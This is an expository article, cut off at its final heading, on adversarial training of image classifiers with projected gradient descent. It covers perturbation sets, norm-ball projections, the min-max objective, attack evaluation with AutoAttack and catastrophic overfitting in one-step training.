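# Perturbation sets in adversarial training with projected gradient descent

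## What does it mean to train a model against a set of perturbations?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. It changes each training example in whatever way raises the model's error most, then fits the model to the changed version, whereas ordinary training uses the examples unchanged. The researcher decides in advance which changes are allowed, and these make up the perturbation set. For a photograph, the set typically allows each pixel to change by no more than some small amount. The usual way to search for the worst change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input in small steps and pulls it back whenever it leaves the set. Adversarial training that uses PGD is called PGD-AT.

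The choice of perturbation set, $S$, determines which attacks the model is trained against, and so which attacks we have reason to expect the trained model to resist.

### Ordinary training and where it falls short

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its output depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on one input whose correct label is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

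Ordinary training aims at a low risk, meaning a low average loss over all the data the classifier might meet:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that examples come from and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. Nobody has $\mathcal{D}$ itself, so in practice one takes $N$ training examples and averages over those:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

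Training then lowers this average by gradient descent on $\theta$.

A low risk implies very little about how a model performs on inputs that $\mathcal{D}$ almost never produces, and some of those inputs are extremely close to ordinary ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image, found by maximising a network's error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify the image.

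The best-known example uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, using the gradient of the loss to choose the direction. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (University of Idaho, *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024).

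Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of $n$ input values, and each value may move by at most $\varepsilon$. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by 7, although each input moves by only 0.007.

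Training has to search for the directions that cause errors, because random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and training on it helps very little. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on two kinds of random noise still got 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples wrong on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network trained on adversarial examples got 17.9% wrong.

### The min-max objective

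Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal down in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers as long as $x$, and $x+\delta$ is the altered input. The label $y$ stays the same, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the picture's correct label. The inner maximisation, over $\delta\in S$, finds the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can produce on this example with $\theta$ fixed, which is the problem of attacking a given model. The expectation averages these worst cases over the data and gives $\rho(\theta)$, the adversarial risk. Training is the outer minimisation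 of this risk over $\theta$.

If $S$ contains only the zero perturbation, $\rho(\theta)$ is the ordinary risk. Adding other perturbations to $S$ cannot lower the adversarial risk, because the adversary can still leave the input unchanged.

For logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-y(w^\top x+b)})$, where $b$ is a constant offset, and a perturbation adds $y\,w^\top\delta$ to the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$. An adversary who may move each input value by up to $\varepsilon$ can push the margin down by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$ and no further. The worst-case loss is therefore

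$$\max_{\delta\in S} L = \ln\Big(1+e^{-y(w^\top x+b)\,+\,\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|}\Big)$$

So adversarial training of this model is ordinary training with the same amount subtracted from every example's margin, and that amount grows with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and the worst-case perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks have no such formula for the worst-case perturbation, so training them this way requires a search like PGD.

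Mądry and colleagues describe a small value of $\rho$ as a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network. Strictly, that holds only as $\rho$ approaches zero, because $\rho$ is an average and can be small even when the network fails on a few examples. With cross-entropy loss, $\rho$ limits how many such examples there can be. A classifier that picks the wrong label gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least 0.69. The share of examples on which some allowed perturbation causes an error is therefore at most $\rho/0.69$. For an adversarial risk $\rho$ of 0.05, at most about 7% of examples are open to attack.

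The bound requires the true maximum, but a search such as PGD returns only the worst point it finds, which may understate that maximum. The bound also does not cover anything outside $S$.

Adversarial training is a large improvement on no defence, but in practice $\rho$ does not get close to zero on harder data, so the training is far from a guarantee of robustness. On MNIST, with shifts of up to 0.3 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, an ordinarily trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a one-step attack. Their adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the corresponding figures for the adversarially trained network were 87.3% and 45.8%.

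### Norm balls, and the difference between S and S(x)

Most papers take $S$ to be a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose size is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. Size is measured by a norm, and three norms are common. The last column of the table gives the most that a perturbation in each ball can add to a linear score $w^\top x$.

| Ball | Condition on $\delta$ | In words | Largest rise in $w^\top x$ |
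|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | Every value may move, none by more than $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$ | The straight-line distance from the original is at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | The sizes of all the moves add up to at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\max_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ |

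The worst perturbation also depends on the ball. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, worked out the best single step for an attacker in each one. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the step changes every pixel by the same amount. In the $\ell_2$ ball, it follows the gradient, so pixels that affect the loss more change more. In the $\ell_1$ ball, it puts the whole change on one pixel or a handful.

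A radius is meaningful only with respect to a norm. A perturbation that shifts 100 pixels by 0.1 each has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1, an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 10. A perturbation that shifts one pixel by 1 has size 1 in all three norms. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the first perturbation but not the second, while an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1 contains the second but not the first.

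$S$ is a set of changes, centred on zero. The set of inputs that the adversary can reach from a particular $x$ is a different object, centred on $x$:

$$S(x) = \{\,x+\delta : \delta\in S\,\}$$

The literature is loose about the distinction between perturbations and perturbed inputs, though this usually causes no problems. Mądry and colleagues define $S$ as a set of perturbations but give "the $\ell_\infty$-ball around $x$", which is a set of perturbed inputs, as the example. The sets $\mathcal{U}_i$ of Shaham and colleagues are neighbourhoods of training points, so they correspond to $S(x_i)$.

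*Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), adds the condition that $x+\delta$ must stay between the lowest and highest possible pixel values. A pure white pixel, for example, can then only get darker. The allowed changes therefore differ from image to image, so $S$ depends on $x$, although most papers write it as if it did not.

### Why the maximum stands inside the expectation

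In the objective, the adversary picks a perturbation after seeing the example, and picks a new one for each. Moving the maximum outside the expectation would describe a weaker adversary, who must commit to a single perturbation and use it on everything. Two examples are enough to see the gap. Say there are two allowed perturbations, with these losses:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| First perturbation | 0 | 2 |
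| Second perturbation | 2 | 0 |

An adversary who can choose a perturbation for each example separately uses the second one on A and the first on B, for an average loss of 2. An adversary who must use the same perturbation on both gets an average loss of 1, whichever one they choose.

The inequality holds in general:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

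For any shared perturbation the adversary chooses, the loss on each example is at most the maximum loss for that example, so the average loss is at most the average of these maxima.

The weaker adversary is still a threat. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) shows that a single, nearly invisible pattern can make a network misclassify most natural images. A defender concerned only with such patterns can train against them directly. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) does this by refining one shared perturbation throughout training instead of starting over for each image. By the inequality, a model with low adversarial risk also has low risk against shared perturbations, but a model that does well against every shared perturbation may still fail against ones tailored to individual images.

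*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) treats the adversarial risk, which allows a different perturbation for each input, as a loose upper bound on the risk from shared perturbations. In its experiments, standard adversarial training gave strong robustness to shared perturbations but considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered data. The order of the maximum and the expectation depends on the attacker, and the maximum belongs inside the expectation if the attacker can look at each input before choosing a perturbation.

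Using a separate perturbation for every example also makes the computation manageable, because finding the worst case over the whole training set splits into $N$ independent searches, one per example. Each training step runs only the searches for the few examples in its current batch.

### Where the formulation comes from

The idea of choosing whatever does best in the worst case is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in papers from 1939 onwards studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. In robust optimisation, a field later built on this idea, the data of a problem may lie anywhere in an "uncertainty set", and one looks for the solution that performs best under the worst data in that set. The perturbation set in adversarial training is an uncertainty set.

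Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked in 2014 that one could see adversarial training as minimising worst-case error against an adversary. Their actual training loss was an even mix of the loss on clean examples and the loss on examples from a one-step attack. The following year two groups made the min-max problem itself the starting point. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, and Shaham and colleagues both wrote down what is, apart from notation, the same finite-sample objective:

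$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{\delta_i\in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Each example has its own $\delta_i$, so the maximum was inside the sum from the start. Both groups replaced the inner problem with a linear approximation that can be solved in one step. Shaham and colleagues thought the inner problem was intractable to solve exactly in general. Their version took only about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

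So the formula already existed in 2017. Mądry and colleagues' contribution was to argue that many steps of PGD, instead of one, can solve the inner problem well enough in practice, and that evaluations should use attacks of the same strength. In criticising earlier results, they noted that Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.7. But an adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can tell one grey square from another. The one-step search had missed this attack, even though it was in the perturbation set.

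The formulation is still standard for image classifiers, judging by a couple of papers from 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines adversarial training by the same min-max formula, including the symbol $S$, and trains its baselines using ten-step PGD in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. It adds a small module inside the network and two loss terms, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, from 44.28% for plain adversarial training to 47.28%.

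Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also list PGD-AT among the field's "solid benchmarks", but they depart further from the objective. They add their own penalty term and train with smaller perturbations on examples that the model gets right only narrowly. In their experiment, shrinking the perturbations on those examples barely affected robustness, while shrinking them on the other examples damaged it badly. If that result holds up, training doesn't need the single radius that the 2017 formula applies to every example.

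## How does projected gradient descent search the set?

The inner maximisation problem is to find the perturbation in $S$ that gives the highest loss. This problem is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), so we can't expect to solve it exactly for a network of useful size. PGD instead follows the gradient of the loss uphill from some point in $S$ and returns the point where it stops. With a different start or step size, it may reach a point with a higher loss.

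### The algorithm

PGD-AT repeats these steps for one batch of training examples after another:

1. For each example, draw a random starting perturbation $\delta^0$ from $S$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x+\delta^k$, keeping $\theta$ fixed.
3. Move the perturbation by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the perturbation has left $S$, project it: replace it with the nearest point in $S$.
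5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the perturbation has moved $K$ times.
6. Update $\theta$ by one step of gradient descent on the loss at $x+\delta^K$, treating $\delta^K$ as a constant.

For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^k, y))\big)$$

where $\Pi_S$ is the projection onto $S$. The search climbs the loss, so the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. Treating $\delta^K$ as a constant in step 6 ignores its dependence on $\theta$, which a classical theorem permits if the search has found a true maximum and the loss is smooth.

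Each step takes a forward and backward pass through the network. Ten-step PGD-AT therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, with ten such passes for the perturbation and one for the parameters. Mądry and colleagues run the search only once per example in each batch, since the example gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

### Steps and projections for the three balls

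A small move $v$ from the current point changes the loss by about $g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The steepest step is the move of size $\alpha$ that makes this product largest, so it depends on the norm used to measure size.

| Ball | Steepest step | Projection onto the ball |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ on every value | Clip each $\delta_i$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ |
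| $\ell_2$ | $\alpha\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | If $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 > \varepsilon$, multiply $\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$ on the value $j$ with the largest $\lvert g_j\rvert$, and zero elsewhere | If $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 > \varepsilon$, shrink every $\lvert\delta_i\rvert$ by the same amount $\lambda$, stopping at zero, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the sizes add up to $\varepsilon$ |

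The $\ell_1$ projection is the least obvious of these. If the perturbation is (7, 4, 2) and the radius is 7, the absolute values add up to 13, which is 6 over the radius. Subtracting 2 from each value gives the projection, (5, 2, 0).

Each step depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. The gradient is tiny wherever the network is confident, so a step proportional to it would barely change the input. Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason for using the gradient's sign, which is that it makes the step size easier to choose.

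### Why the pixel range belongs in the set

In this example, three pixels have values 100, 3 and 250 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and a step of 2. The ball alone would let each pixel move by up to 8 in either direction, but the pixel range limits the second to a fall of 3 and the third to a rise of 5. The search starts at (+5, −2, +5), and the gradient has the signs (+, −, +) at both steps.

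| | Pixel at 100 | Pixel at 3 | Pixel at 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed $\delta$ | −8 to +8 | −3 to +8 | −8 to +5 |
| Start | +5 | −2 | +5 |
| First step | +7 | −4 | +7 |
| Projection | +7 | −3 | +5 |
| Second step | +9 | −5 | +7 |
| Projection | +8 | −3 | +5 |

The pixels are now 108, 0 and 255. The perturbation is at a corner of the allowed set, and further steps with the same signs won't move it.

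The $\ell_\infty$ ball and the pixel range each limit every pixel to an interval, so clipping to both, in either order, finds the nearest allowed point. In the other two balls, the pixels share one budget. When a pixel reaches the limit of its range, more of the budget is left for the other pixels, and a projection that doesn't account for this can leave it unused.

The order of projection and clipping can change the result in an $\ell_2$ ball. For example, with a radius of 5, a step might propose the perturbation (6, 8) for two pixels, the first of which is already pure white and cannot rise. Projecting onto the ball gives (3, 4), and clipping to the pixel range then gives (0, 4), which is shorter than the radius allows. Clipping first gives (0, 8), and projecting that onto the ball gives (0, 5), the nearest valid point. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers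 for Adversarial Robustness*, show that neither order finds the nearest point in every case. Both orders always return a valid perturbation, but in their experience clipping first gave a much better approximation.

The waste is worst in the $\ell_1$ ball. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, examined two earlier $\ell_1$ attacks that projected onto the ball and clipped afterwards. If the first pixel in the earlier example, (7, 4, 2) with a radius of 7, can rise by only 2, projecting onto the ball gives (5, 2, 0), and clipping then leaves (2, 2, 0), which uses 4 of the 7 units. The exact projection onto the overlap of the ball and the pixel range is (2, 3.5, 1.5), which uses all 7. Croce and Hein prove that clipping afterwards never leaves a larger perturbation than the exact projection does, and that under fairly weak conditions it leaves a smaller one. An attack that clips afterwards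 therefore cannot reach some parts of $S$. The exact projection takes essentially the same computing time, so there is little reason to clip afterwards instead.

The pixel range also changes the steepest step. With pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, common radii for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$. The $\ell_1$ step in the table above would change a single value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1. The steepest valid step instead pushes the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest, until the changes total 12. If pixel values are spread evenly, each has room to move by 0.5 on average, so a total change of 12 takes about 24 values. Croce and Hein's exact calculation gives slightly more.

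A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing two dozen at a time is slow. The $\ell_1$-APGD attack starts by changing a fifth of the values in each step and changes fewer as it goes. On a network trained to resist $\ell_2$ attacks, 100 steps of SLIDE, an earlier attack, reduced accuracy to 32.3%, while the same number of $\ell_1$-APGD steps reduced it to 27.1%. Only part of that gap comes from the projection, since $\ell_1$-APGD also adapts its step size.

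### The 2017 experiments

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested in $\ell_\infty$ balls, with these settings and results:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 |
| Radius $\varepsilon$ | 0.3 | 8 |
| Search during training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under a one-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
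| Accuracy under the strongest PGD attack | 89.3% (100 steps, best of 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Within each column, the network and the perturbation set stay the same, and only the search improves. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.4% when the 40-step attack used 20 starts instead of one. Each measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better search may find errors that the attack missed.

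In CIFAR-10 training, the search takes seven steps of 2, which is too few to cross a ball 16 wide. A pixel that starts at −8 and moves up at every step reaches only +6. With uniform random starts, one pixel in eight begins too far from the opposite edge to reach it, and it falls short by at most 2. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide. This shortfall matters less because most pixels in a scanned digit are close to pure black or white, so the pixel range leaves them only about 0.3 to move in.

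The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the digits well from unaltered images. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss in training. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a standard network's layers ten times wider.

### Does PGD stand for every gradient-based attack?

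Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find significantly higher losses than PGD does, and therefore that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks.

The main evidence came from running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images per dataset, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. So the loss has many separate peaks of about the same height, and it hardly matters which one the search reaches.

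This is decent evidence that PGD's result doesn't depend much on luck. It is weaker evidence that PGD finds the maximum, because all 100,000 runs used the same loss function and kind of step, and could all have missed the same higher peak. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated higher peaks may exist. The sample of ten images is also small.

A loss curve that levels off is weak evidence by itself of how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD's path step by step on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had average loss curves that looked similar. The study covers a single small architecture, so this is more a reason for caution than an established result.

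Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a harder test and traced PGD's failures to two causes. The first is the fixed step size, which makes the loss level off after a few steps, no matter how many remain. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD stops moving. Multiplying all the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, by a large constant makes the gradient zero in this way without changing any of the network's decisions, so the network is no more robust than before.

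To fix the step size, their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. It halves them whenever too few recent steps have raised the loss, and each time goes back to the best point so far. To fix the vanishing gradient, they replace cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between logits:

$$\frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

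Here $z_{\text{right}}$ is the logit of the correct label, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any other label, and $z_{\text{first}}$ and $z_{\text{third}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two use Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a version of the ratio loss that aims at particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under all four attacks.

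The networks of Mądry and colleagues lost only a little robust accuracy when tested with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy fell to 44.04% from an earlier figure that Croce and Hein list as 47.04%, slightly above the 45.8% in the 2017 paper. On MNIST, it fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. Many other defences had much larger drops. Of 49 networks without random components, all but one scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30.

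So the conjecture looks roughly right for networks trained with plain PGD-AT but unreliable for others. Even a modest change to the training loss can make PGD overestimate a network's robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently. Its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

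On MNIST, Square Attack alone brought accuracy down to 88.56%, while none of the three gradient-based attacks got below 90.57%. Square Attack's random search found errors inside the ball that the gradient-based attacks had missed. This doesn't strictly contradict a conjecture that covers only gradient-based attacks, but a defender cares about errors in $S$ however an attacker finds them. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attacks were far stronger, reducing accuracy to about 44%, compared with 53% for Square Attack.

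AutoAttack doesn't guarantee the maximum either. Liang and colleagues ran two of its attacks well past their default limits on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. For many images, the attacks found the best point only after passing those limits.

### One-step training and label leaking

The search accounts for most of the computation in PGD-AT, so the obvious way to reduce it is to take fewer steps. The extreme case is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. It starts at the unaltered image and changes every pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, except for pixels that hit the end of their range. A network trained this way is therefore trained only on corners of the ball.

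Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. They attributed this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, so the pattern of shifts carries information about the label. The network can learn to recognise this pattern, which helps only against attacks that produce the same pattern. At small radii, the loss is often close to linear across the whole ball. FGSM then finds points close to those PGD would find, and is a reasonable substitute.

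Shafahi and colleagues proposed a different way to reduce computation in 2019, known as "free" adversarial training. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the input and the parameters, and the free method uses them to update the perturbation and $\theta$ at the same time. It repeats this several times on each batch and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that the method still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, while ordinary training takes minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet.

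Wong, Rice and Kolter suspected that the free method worked because it starts each search from the perturbation carried over from the previous batch. They went back to FGSM and added a random start. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that the resulting networks performed comparably to PGD-trained ones, even under strong attacks.

An example suggests why the random start helps. Suppose $\varepsilon = 8$ and one step adds 8 to the perturbation of a pixel far from either end of its range. If the perturbation starts above zero, it overshoots, and the projection sets it to +8. If it starts below zero, it ends between 0 and +8. With uniform random starts, about half the pixels land inside their interval instead of at its edge, and in different places each time.

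Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation included all of these methods. The networks differ in size as well as in training, so small gaps in the table mean little.

| Training | Data | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy as first reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| "Free" | CIFAR-10 | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| One step, random start | CIFAR-10 | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
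| PGD | MNIST | 98.53% | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| One step, random start | MNIST | 98.50% | 88.77% | 82.93% |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step network's accuracy under AutoAttack is within a percentage point of the PGD network's, but its accuracy on unaltered images is almost four points lower. On MNIST, where the radius is a much larger share of the pixel range, the one-step network is more than five points less robust than the PGD network. Almost none of that gap appeared in the originally reported figures.

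### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training also has a more abrupt failure, which Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, a network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but remains robust to the one-step attack it trains on, so monitoring only the one-step attack will not reveal the failure.

Suppose a network's loss on some image is 0.5 with no perturbation, 4 when a certain group of pixels has moved by +4, and 0.3 when they have moved by +8. A single step of 8 passes the peak and lands where the loss is only 0.3, while PGD, moving in steps of 2, reaches the peak. Training on the one-step result doesn't push the network to lower the peak, because the training loss never includes it.

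The random start makes catastrophic overfitting less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that FGSM with a random start and free training are both prone to it. Stopping training early avoids the collapse but produces a worse model. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows a case where one-step training with a random start collapses in the ninth pass through the data, at a radius of 16/255, twice the usual one.

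Lin connects the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, in which the one-step perturbation fails to mislead the network, defeating the purpose of the inner maximisation. Training on these examples further distorts the network's decision boundary, which produces more of them. Lin also finds that the collapsed network depends on shortcuts in some of its layers that resist the training attack without making the network robust.

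Taking more steps does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. Croce and Hein saw it in their $\ell_1$ experiments even with multi-step PGD, and an earlier group had reported less than 8% robust accuracy for a network trained this way at a radius of 12. Croce and Hein suspect that standard $\ell_1$ PGD always changes about the same number of pixels, so training never covers most of the ball. Training with ten steps of $\ell_1$-APGD, which varies that number, produced a network with 60.3% robust accuracy under their $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack. The next best network they tested reached 51.9%, but it had been trained to resist perturbations in several norms at once.

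Croce and Hein offer this only as a hypothesis, but it fits the one-step results. In all of these failures, the training examples come from a narrow part of $S$. The number of steps matters mainly because it affects how much of $S$ the search visits. For $\ell_\infty$ training, Gowal and colleagues put the practical minimum at about seven steps. Networks trained with fewer steps, and without special care, often end up with gradients that mislead PGD. They found no significant improvement beyond ten steps.

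### Remedies

Some remedies try to make a single step good enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a loss term that penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at $x$ and the gradient at a random nearby point. If the direction hardly changes across the ball, the loss has no peaks that a single step would miss, so one step does nearly as well as many. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in their experiments and narrowed the gap to PGD training. However, it needs an extra round of differentiation, which uses up some of the time that one-step training saves.

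*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge Aranda et al., 2022) introduces N-FGSM, which draws the starting noise from a ball whose radius $k$ may exceed $\varepsilon$. It treats the noisy image as the training example, takes one step from there, and doesn't clip the result. If the step has size $\varepsilon$, a pixel can end up as far as $k+\varepsilon$ from its original value. The method takes little compute and prevents the collapse, but it does so by training on points outside the stated perturbation set, so its objective is not quite the min-max objective for $S$.

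*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) sorts more than a dozen one-step methods by what they change. Some adapt the step size to each example. Others start from the perturbation stored for each image in the previous pass through the data, which in effect spreads a multi-step search over all of training. Lin's two remedies are to suppress abnormal examples and to perturb the network's weights during training so that the shortcuts stop working.

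You and Lee themselves leave the search alone and change the loss that $\theta$ minimises. Write $f(x)$ for the network's logits, $L(f)$ for the cross-entropy as a function of them, and $\Delta = f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for the change that the perturbation causes. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits and its curvature is at most one half, which gives

$$L(f(x+\delta)) \le L(f(x)) + \Delta^\top \nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac14\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

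The method minimises the right-hand side of the bound. The first term is the loss on the unaltered image, the second is small when the logits move in a harmless direction, and the third penalises any movement. For example, with two classes, the first of which is correct, the logits might be (2, 0) on the unaltered image and (0.5, 0.5) on the perturbed one. The perturbed loss is then 0.69 and the bound is 0.99, so the network is penalised by an extra 0.30 because its logits moved so far. Because the bound can overestimate the loss too much late in training, one version of the method gradually shifts the weight back to the ordinary loss.

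You and Lee report that the new loss significantly improves the robustness of existing one-step methods with little extra time, and they measure a smoother loss around the training images. But the inequality holds only for the $\delta$ that the search returned. If one step misses the point of highest loss, the bound does not limit the loss there, and any protection has to come from the smoothing.

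## What is the expectation in the training loss taken over?

PGD-AT computes its training loss on altered images, so people sometimes describe its objective as an expectation over adversarial examples. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, though, the expectation is over unaltered data:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Each example $(x,y)$ comes from $\mathcal{D}$, which doesn't depend on the model.

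The description in terms of adversarial examples is also correct, as long as the distribution may change with $\theta$. Suppose the adversary replaces each $x$ with a point in $S(x)$ where the loss is highest. The altered examples then follow a new distribution, the adversarial distribution $\mathcal{D}_\theta$, and the adversarial risk is the ordinary average loss under it:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\mathcal{D}_\theta}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]$$

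Here $\theta$ affects both the loss and the distribution. In ordinary training it affects only the loss.

### An example with two data points

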